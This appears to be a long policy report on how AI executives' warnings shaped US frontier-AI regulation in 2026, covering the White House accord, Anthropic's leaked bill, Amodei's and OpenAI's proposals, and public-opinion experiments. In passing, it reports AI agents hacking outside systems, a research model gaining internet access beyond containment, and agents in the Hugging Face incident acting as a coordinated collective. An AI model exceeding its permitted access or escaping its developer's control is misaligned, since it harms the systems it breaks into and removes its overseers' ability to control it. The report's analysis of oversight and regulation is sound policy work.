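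The incidents explain less of the public reaction. People had known about them for weeks when Coxon resigned, but Axios traces the online panic to his post and to Hubinger's reply. By its account, people were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Those warnings came from employees, one of whom had just given up his job. Under Calvert's theory of biased advice, we would expect them to carry more weight than warnings from a chief executive.

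The effect of Amodei's essay is hard to separate from the effect of the incident. The incident made his fears concrete, and he gave readers a reason to care about it even though it had done little harm. He wrote that it would be easy to dismiss it as one company's failure, but that every frontier developer ought to act as if it had happened to them. Without that argument, some lawmakers might have seen only a security lapse at OpenAI and asked only for better security there. But the essay would surely have been received less well if its main example had been hypothetical, as the examples mostly were in 2023.

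Axios also notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Politicians close to an election had reason to respond to that discontent, whatever they thought about rogue agents.

### Who would pay the evaluators?

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, published the most detailed objection to Amodei's plan, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), on 17 September. He accepts that Amodei believes what he says and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they ever get in its way.

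Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He then asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators, and how much. By his account, the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, or about $80,000, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would resemble bank supervision less than the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

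The banking comparison suggests that payment is only part of the problem. American national banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't dismiss a supervisor whose findings they dislike, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement at any time. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

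METR states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models and tokens for its evaluations and research. An evaluator that needs such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The British AI Safety Institute was in the same position when it tested models by agreement. Yet METR also published the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei cited when describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". An evaluator without legal powers can evidently still embarrass a company, though it is unclear whether it can stop one.

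Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and Heck asked for a law that could block a model. Karpf partly acknowledges this when he complains that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone else. They actually disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause, as its former chair Lina Khan had urged. The commission could do this under existing law, without waiting for Congress. But Trump's appointees ran the commission in 2026, so Karpf's remedy depended on the same administration as Amodei's.

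The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a cruder version of the charge, writing that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. None of the three steps mentions open models, though a limit on the pace of progress would restrict anyone who wanted to publish a frontier model.

### What the companies stood to gain

In its report of 27 September, AP asked the same question about both chief executives. Citing analysts, experts and former government evaluators, it answered that the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. They also needed new capital before selling shares to the public, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

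Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and suppliers of computing power. This differs from Ng and LeCun's 2023 accusation because such a moat needs no licensing law. If customers and investors believe that only a few companies can handle a dangerous technology, smaller rivals will struggle to raise money even without regulation.

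A coordinated slowdown would also let the leading company keep its lead, and Karpf believes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. He meant this to make the plan acceptable, but it also makes his support weaker evidence of his sincerity, because support is more convincing when the supporter has something to lose.

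Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the older complaint that talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing dangers. She said military AI systems were already being used to kill people. AP wrote that the companies benefited from turning the conversation away from awkward subjects, including uncontrolled hacking. That charge doesn't fit Amodei's essay, which gave a hacking incident as one of its two reasons for slowing down and linked to Anthropic's own incident. The charge has more force when applied to military uses of AI.

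Both companies replied to AP. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true, although its proposals had varied a good deal. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and added that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A pause costs money, so her reply counters the suspicion that the warnings were empty. It is also the kind of remark we would expect if the warnings reassured lawmakers, because it directs attention to what a responsible company is already doing.

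The companies' plans to sell shares make their leaders' motives harder to judge. According to Basu, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so a prospectus tends to list everything that might go wrong, and the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders were afraid. Karpf argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Altman, whom Karpf considers less sincere than Amodei, said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which made it easier to wait.

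### The text of the accord

On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The accord is one page of text and a separate page of signatures.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Trump signed, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that companies training and deploying frontier models should put four layers of controls and audits in place.

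| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule executives |
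| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | How often, with what access, and at whose expense |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | What follows if the committee does nothing |

The accord has no deadline or penalty and gives nobody the power to stop a release. The reports go to the company's own board. Although the meeting followed public appeals for a slowdown, the text does not limit the pace of development. The companies agreed only to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is a small part of what Amodei meant by democratic coordination. The outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluator Amodei proposed, but the accord does not promise the auditor access like an employee's.

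Illinois's audit law specifies the missing details, including how often audits must take place, what auditors may see and which financial ties they may not have. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so even this law does not fully resolve Karpf's objection, but it does let the state punish a company that skips the audit.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promised to carry out the controls whether or not anyone required them to. The companies had offered their 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived, whereas in 2026 the signatories described a law only as a possibility. As worded, such a law would codify these four layers, none of which includes the power to block a model, which Anthropic had requested on 12 September.

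The list of signatories suggests that they gave up little by signing. Of the three leaders who had signed the risk statement, only Amodei signed the accord himself. Zuckerberg and Huang signed too, though both had played down the danger. By Spence's reasoning, a pledge that both the most worried and the least worried chief executives will sign is no evidence of which of them is afraid.

### Self-policing, or a start

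The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

Sacks's reaction comes closest to fitting the view that the warnings reassured lawmakers. He appeared to consider the matter settled because the companies that had warned of the danger had now taken responsibility for it. A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of frightening people to capture its regulators, but he seems to have found its safety promises credible once they required no regulator.

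Amodei's position was more awkward than his phrase suggests. In June he had asked for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a government power to block or reverse a release, and the accord he now signed contained neither. He also said at the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, that if everyone worked with the president, "we can win safely". That remark gave no hint that he thought a swarm of AI agents might seize the internet within a year.

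That same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing roughly the work the accord assigns to an internal team, and their superiors did not listen. A board committee might have helped, but the accord still relies on companies to police themselves, which by this account OpenAI had failed to do.

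### Did the accord take the place of a law?

The accord could have displaced binding rules only if the federal government would otherwise have adopted some, and there is little evidence that it would have. Trump had ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws in December 2025. His June order on frontier models ruled out licensing, and in September he called the danger a hoax. In the terms of the worked example, a president who puts the chance of grave danger near zero has no case for outside rules, however badly he thinks the developers would handle it. Trump therefore had reason to refuse regulation whether or not Amodei signed the accord.

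The preference for voluntary measures also came before September's warnings. The June order already relied on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and the administration kept that framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI safeguards asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Meanwhile, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing some companies' models, as AP noted. The accord added a public text, outside auditors and board committees.

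The accord did not change state laws, because a voluntary pledge cannot override a statute. Its audit provisions go beyond what California requires and take effect sooner than Illinois's, but officials cannot enforce them.

The accord was probably close to the most that this administration would accept, but the companies had helped to make the voluntary route respectable. When Trump signed the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out, though Chris Lehane of OpenAI added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". A company that wants government contracts, and that had seen the administration cut off its foreign customers in June, has obvious reasons to be polite, but when the people who issue the warnings are polite, a less attentive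 politician will still conclude that things are going reasonably well.

Refusing to sign would have been a far more informative signal from Amodei than his signature, because he would have risked the president's anger for the sake of a stricter rule. But it might have achieved little, since Trump would still have had five other companies' signatures and Anthropic would have lost whatever influence it had over the next version. Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering whether to turn the accord into law, so keeping that influence may have had some value.

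The view that the companies reassured politicians is more plausible for Congress than for Trump. Members who believed the warnings but disliked regulation could cite the accord, in which the companies promised that their controls would give the public confidence in the technology, as a reason to wait, much as Sunak later cited the companies' cooperation with British testers. But they would have to explain why one signatory, Amodei, disagreed. He kept asking for a binding law after he signed, and in November he set out the principles he thought it should follow.

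## Renewed calls for binding law, October to December 2026

The companies kept warning of danger after signing the White House accord, but their requests changed from month to month. Anthropic offered Congress a fairly weak bill in October and a much stronger set of principles in November. OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence without naming anyone to enforce them.

### The New York City Council hearing

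On 5 October, six days after the accord, the New York City Council heard from current and former employees of the leading AI companies. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture and asked for more oversight. Jacob Coxon testified that, on the current path, he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could lead to extinction. He said the companies moved fast and fixed things later, which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for AI.

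Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were intensely focused on safety. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them for a numerical estimate of the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because all were unacceptable. Dwyer added that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that what mattered was the commitment to safety, and that OpenAI had it.

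Menin had asked how likely the danger was, but Dwyer answered by describing how seriously OpenAI took it. Dwyer had a point, since a 1% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act. If warnings reassure lawmakers, this kind of answer should do so, but it did not reassure Menin, who heard former employees contradict it in the same room.

The council was considering bills that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval of AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local government. That committed Anthropic to very little, because the company could still decide which of the bills counted as smart.

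### Trump's task force and talk of guardrails

The day before the hearing, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Three weeks earlier he had called the danger a hoax. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).

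Trump's tone had changed more than his policy. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). He had stopped denying the danger outright, which removed one obstacle to a law. It is hard to say how much the executives contributed to this change, because when it happened rogue AI agents had been in the news since July, voters were unhappy about AI, and an election was weeks away.

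### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft showed more clearly than any essay what the company would accept.

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's. California uses them to determine what a developer must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could intervene, and added that the risk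 must be imminent. With a model that might escape control, proof that the risk is imminent could come too late to be useful.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

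Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified themselves, and the companies could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It gave the department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules if they turned out to be too weak.

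Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced in the House in July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer. The bill would override state frontier laws too. But Hashim judged it much stronger than Anthropic's draft, which arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic's draft had better provisions on security, models that break out of containment and AI that automates AI research.

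Hashim thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. That is plausible, because in June the administration had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers almost overnight, and the draft would have barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. A company can reasonably fear both its own technology and arbitrary officials. Still, Amodei had asked in June for a government power to block or reverse releases, and four months later his company offered lawmakers a version that officials could rarely have used.

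In response to the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### AI in the November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and were due to take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These concerns differed from the dangers that Amodei and Altman had warned about for three years.

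The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, that groups favouring safety rules had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's experience suggests that sponsoring such a bill need not end a political career, even in a conservative state. His frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it unfixable, but he then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons for preferring him.

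A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who had run the closed-door forums of 2023, said Senate Democrats would make AI a top priority. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two academics who disagreed about the Democrats' chances of success. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed, and thought it possible but unlikely that a bipartisan two-thirds majority in each house would override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate.

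The threat of a veto also affects what kind of bill is worth writing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the prospect that a bill would have to be light enough for Trump to sign. Someone who believes Coxon would be much less pleased by that constraint.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. He proposed that federal law should contain five things:

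- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use and training itself.
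- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit evaluators of the kind that Anthropic had accepted voluntarily in September.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training goes beyond Amodei's June request, which concerned releases. Licensing testers would address Bullock's objection to evaluators who certify themselves. Amodei did ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, so the worry behind the October draft remained.

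He suggested enforcing the speed limit with a waiting period, during which a significantly more capable model could not help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, which testers would have to examine each model before it contributed to the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Amodei gave no rate for the fifth principle, which would be the hardest of the five to write into a statute because somebody would have to measure progress across rival companies.

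Amodei responded to the objection that China would catch up. He said the United States should block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights and stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States and would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

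The essay contains an unusually direct argument against taking reassurance from company leaders' warnings. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argued that a single careless developer could endanger the public, however well its rivals behaved. By that argument, a senator's good impression of Amodei is not enough reason to rely on self-regulation. Amodei also repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, so he wanted the law to supervise development rather than stop it.

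But principles are easier to state than to write into a bill. The October draft had left out much of what the earlier essay proposed, and as of 30 November Anthropic had not yet shown that a revised draft would match the new essay.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

The same day, Altman and Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future". They warned that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

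*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the memo's two principles. The first is that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which they could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, the first of which should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

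To measure progress, OpenAI favoured perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a geometric mean of 0.25 and a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

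An outsider with access to a model can calculate its perplexity, provided everyone uses the same text and splits it up in the same way. But perplexity doesn't directly measure danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if one of them, after further training as an agent, was much better at breaking into computers.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed OpenAI's memo as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that accepted the second principle would have to hold back a model it couldn't show to be safe. But as the principle is written, the company itself would judge whether the model was safe. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had at least proposed an international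 authority with inspectors. By 2026 they thought superintelligence was much closer, and their proposal was vaguer about who would enforce the limits.

| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November | OpenAI's memo, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal statute | Federal statute | Agreement among companies |
| Who checks | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Nobody named |
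| Who can stop a model | A federal court, on a petition from the Commerce Department | The government, after an administrative process | Nobody named |
| Limit on progress | Provisions on automated AI research | A waiting period and an industry-wide pace | Capability thresholds that can loosen |

Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Of these leaders, only Amodei had set out what a statute should contain.

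### Fixed costs and small models

David Sacks replied to Amodei the same day, objecting that big companies can absorb fixed costs but the makers of small custom models can't.

How far this is true depends on which models the law covers. Sacks had made a similar complaint about the October draft, which treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now use about 10^27 operations, which is 100 times the cutoff. If the computation used to train leading models quadrupled each year, a model at the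 cutoff would have been at the frontier in about the middle of 2023.

That helps Sacks, because Amodei himself wrote in September that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. But developers have since learned to get more out of the same computation, so a model trained with 10^25 operations today can be considerably more capable than one from 2023.

A higher threshold or an exemption for small firms would answer most of the objection. California already limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter to remove most safeguards. A rule that reached these models would have to cover small developers, which would impose the costs Sacks describes. Congress could ease this trade-off by having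 a public agency do the testing at public expense, which Amodei's second principle would allow.

Other conservatives were also unenthusiastic. Terry (2026) wrote in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had twice paused some of its model development. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI gives those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

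It probably did, but a company with no fear of human extinction might also have stopped to repair a containment failure, especially with a senator already investigating the previous one. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a fault it has found, but weaker evidence that its leaders believe their larger warnings.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts as they used to. They also said that competing versions of events were circulating, and they wrote theirs just after losing their jobs. If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, OpenAI became less able to notice the next fault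 in the same month it resumed training.

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by about six weeks, from November to January, and pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Because nothing had forced Anthropic to wait, this delay is more informative than OpenAI's pauses. The company also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on making future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested for the law, though a company has more to lose by waiting alone than when its rivals must wait too.

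The delay may not have cost much. EconoTimes reported that Wedbush, an investment firm, expected Amodei's essay to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing power. Some of the restraint may also have been unavoidable, and holding back a product that would bring lawsuits or a government ban is partly ordinary prudence. According to an Axios report that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees at both companies believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

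Both companies kept building AI models. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

These sacrifices can also weaken the case for a law. In September Sacks told CBS News that safety was the developers' responsibility (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He could now point to developers who were delaying their models although no law required it. Amodei seems to have anticipated this argument, since he presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards rules that should bind everyone.

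### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, with a prospectus that warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Altman had put off OpenAI's listing, saying that safety decisions came first, though the company could still raise billions privately.

That warning is not necessarily a confession, because American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the material risks of the investment. The disclosure also protects the company, since buyers will find it harder to claim they were not warned if a disaster or a new law later destroys the value of the shares.

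Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would print a catastrophic-risk warning in its prospectus with a probability of 0.95 if the danger were grave and 0.90 if it were not. A lawmaker who had put the probability of grave danger at 0.30 would raise it only to 0.31 after reading the warning. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies about including one, because its chief executive, Amodei, had spent three years warning of mass death, and a prospectus that left the subject out would have invited a lawsuit. Its warning adds almost nothing to what he had already said in public.

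Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (October 2026) that, under the terms of the sale, public shareholders would have almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Investors who disliked another six-week delay could sell their shares but could not easily overrule Amodei. This makes future restraint more believable, but leaves it up to the people who run the company.

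### The law in early December

Congress had passed no law on frontier models. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had left committee and none had reached the House floor. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen still described "no new laws, no real enforcement". Neither the task force nor the accord had given any federal official a new legal power to stop a dangerous model.

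California, New York and Illinois still had the only binding rules on frontier safety in the United States, and only California's law was in force. Amodei now wanted a power to block training, which none of the three laws includes. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would both have replaced much of what those laws require.

Unpassed bills expire when Congress's term ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The new Congress would be more willing to regulate AI, but the president had just said he opposed robust regulation in any form.

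## What surveys and experiments show about how warnings are heard

A warning can influence legislators indirectly, by changing what their voters want. People who hear a company head describe a catastrophe may conclude that someone outside the company needs the power to prevent it, which would spur regulation, or that the company is dealing with it, which would reassure them. By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans were worried about AI, wanted rules for it and distrusted the people who run the companies. It is much less clear that the executives' warnings caused these views.

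### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the warnings had claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

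Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

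| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

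The headlines made people take existential danger somewhat more seriously. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

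This is fairly good evidence that extinction stories don't crowd out an individual's other worries. But a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a committee has to choose which bills to hear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

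The experiments provide less evidence about outside restriction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the main text of their article does not report those results. They measured reactions to a single reading, while a legislator or voter may hear the same warning for years. They also did not vary who gave the warning, so they could not test whether a chief executive's name makes a difference.

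### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No experiment found for this report isolates the effect of a company head's warning on support for regulation. The closest, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gave AI experts one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a Wired article that did not mention existential risk.

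An independent scientist, a technology executive and a former employee are roughly the right people to compare, but their texts differ too. Joy's essay concentrates on technologies other than AI, and Aschenbrenner's describes a vivid near-future scenario, so readers may have reacted to the text rather than its author. The participants were also specialists, who have less need than a voter or a senator to rely on someone else's authority.

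Another experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks and measures people's views before and after they read it. This design can show whether alarming material changes people's views, but not whether the source of the material matters.

A better experiment would keep the warning the same and vary the speaker. Readers would see it attributed to an AI company's chief executive, an independent scientist, a former employee, or no one. Half of each group would also read a paragraph about the company's safety staff and plans, because real warnings often come with one. A separate control group would read nothing.

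Researchers would then ask participants how likely a grave danger is, whether developers could manage it by themselves, and whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model. The first two questions correspond to p and q in the worked example of the lawmaker. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) similarly treats perceived risk and trust in AI companies as separate predictors of support for slowing or banning AI, using a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023. An experiment could show whether a warning changed perceived risk or trust, which a single survey cannot do.

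If the warnings spur demands for restriction, people who read the chief executive's warning should support the blocking power more than people who read nothing. If the warnings reassure, confidence in the developers should rise enough to offset the alarm, especially among those who read about the safety plans. If about half of people support the power to begin with, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Nine groups would require about 14,000 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

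### Concern before and after May 2023

Polls can't separate the effect of one warning from that of other news, but they can show whether opinion moved around the time of the warning. On 3 April 2023, just after the pause letter and six weeks before Altman testified to the Senate, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has repeated the question since.

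| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

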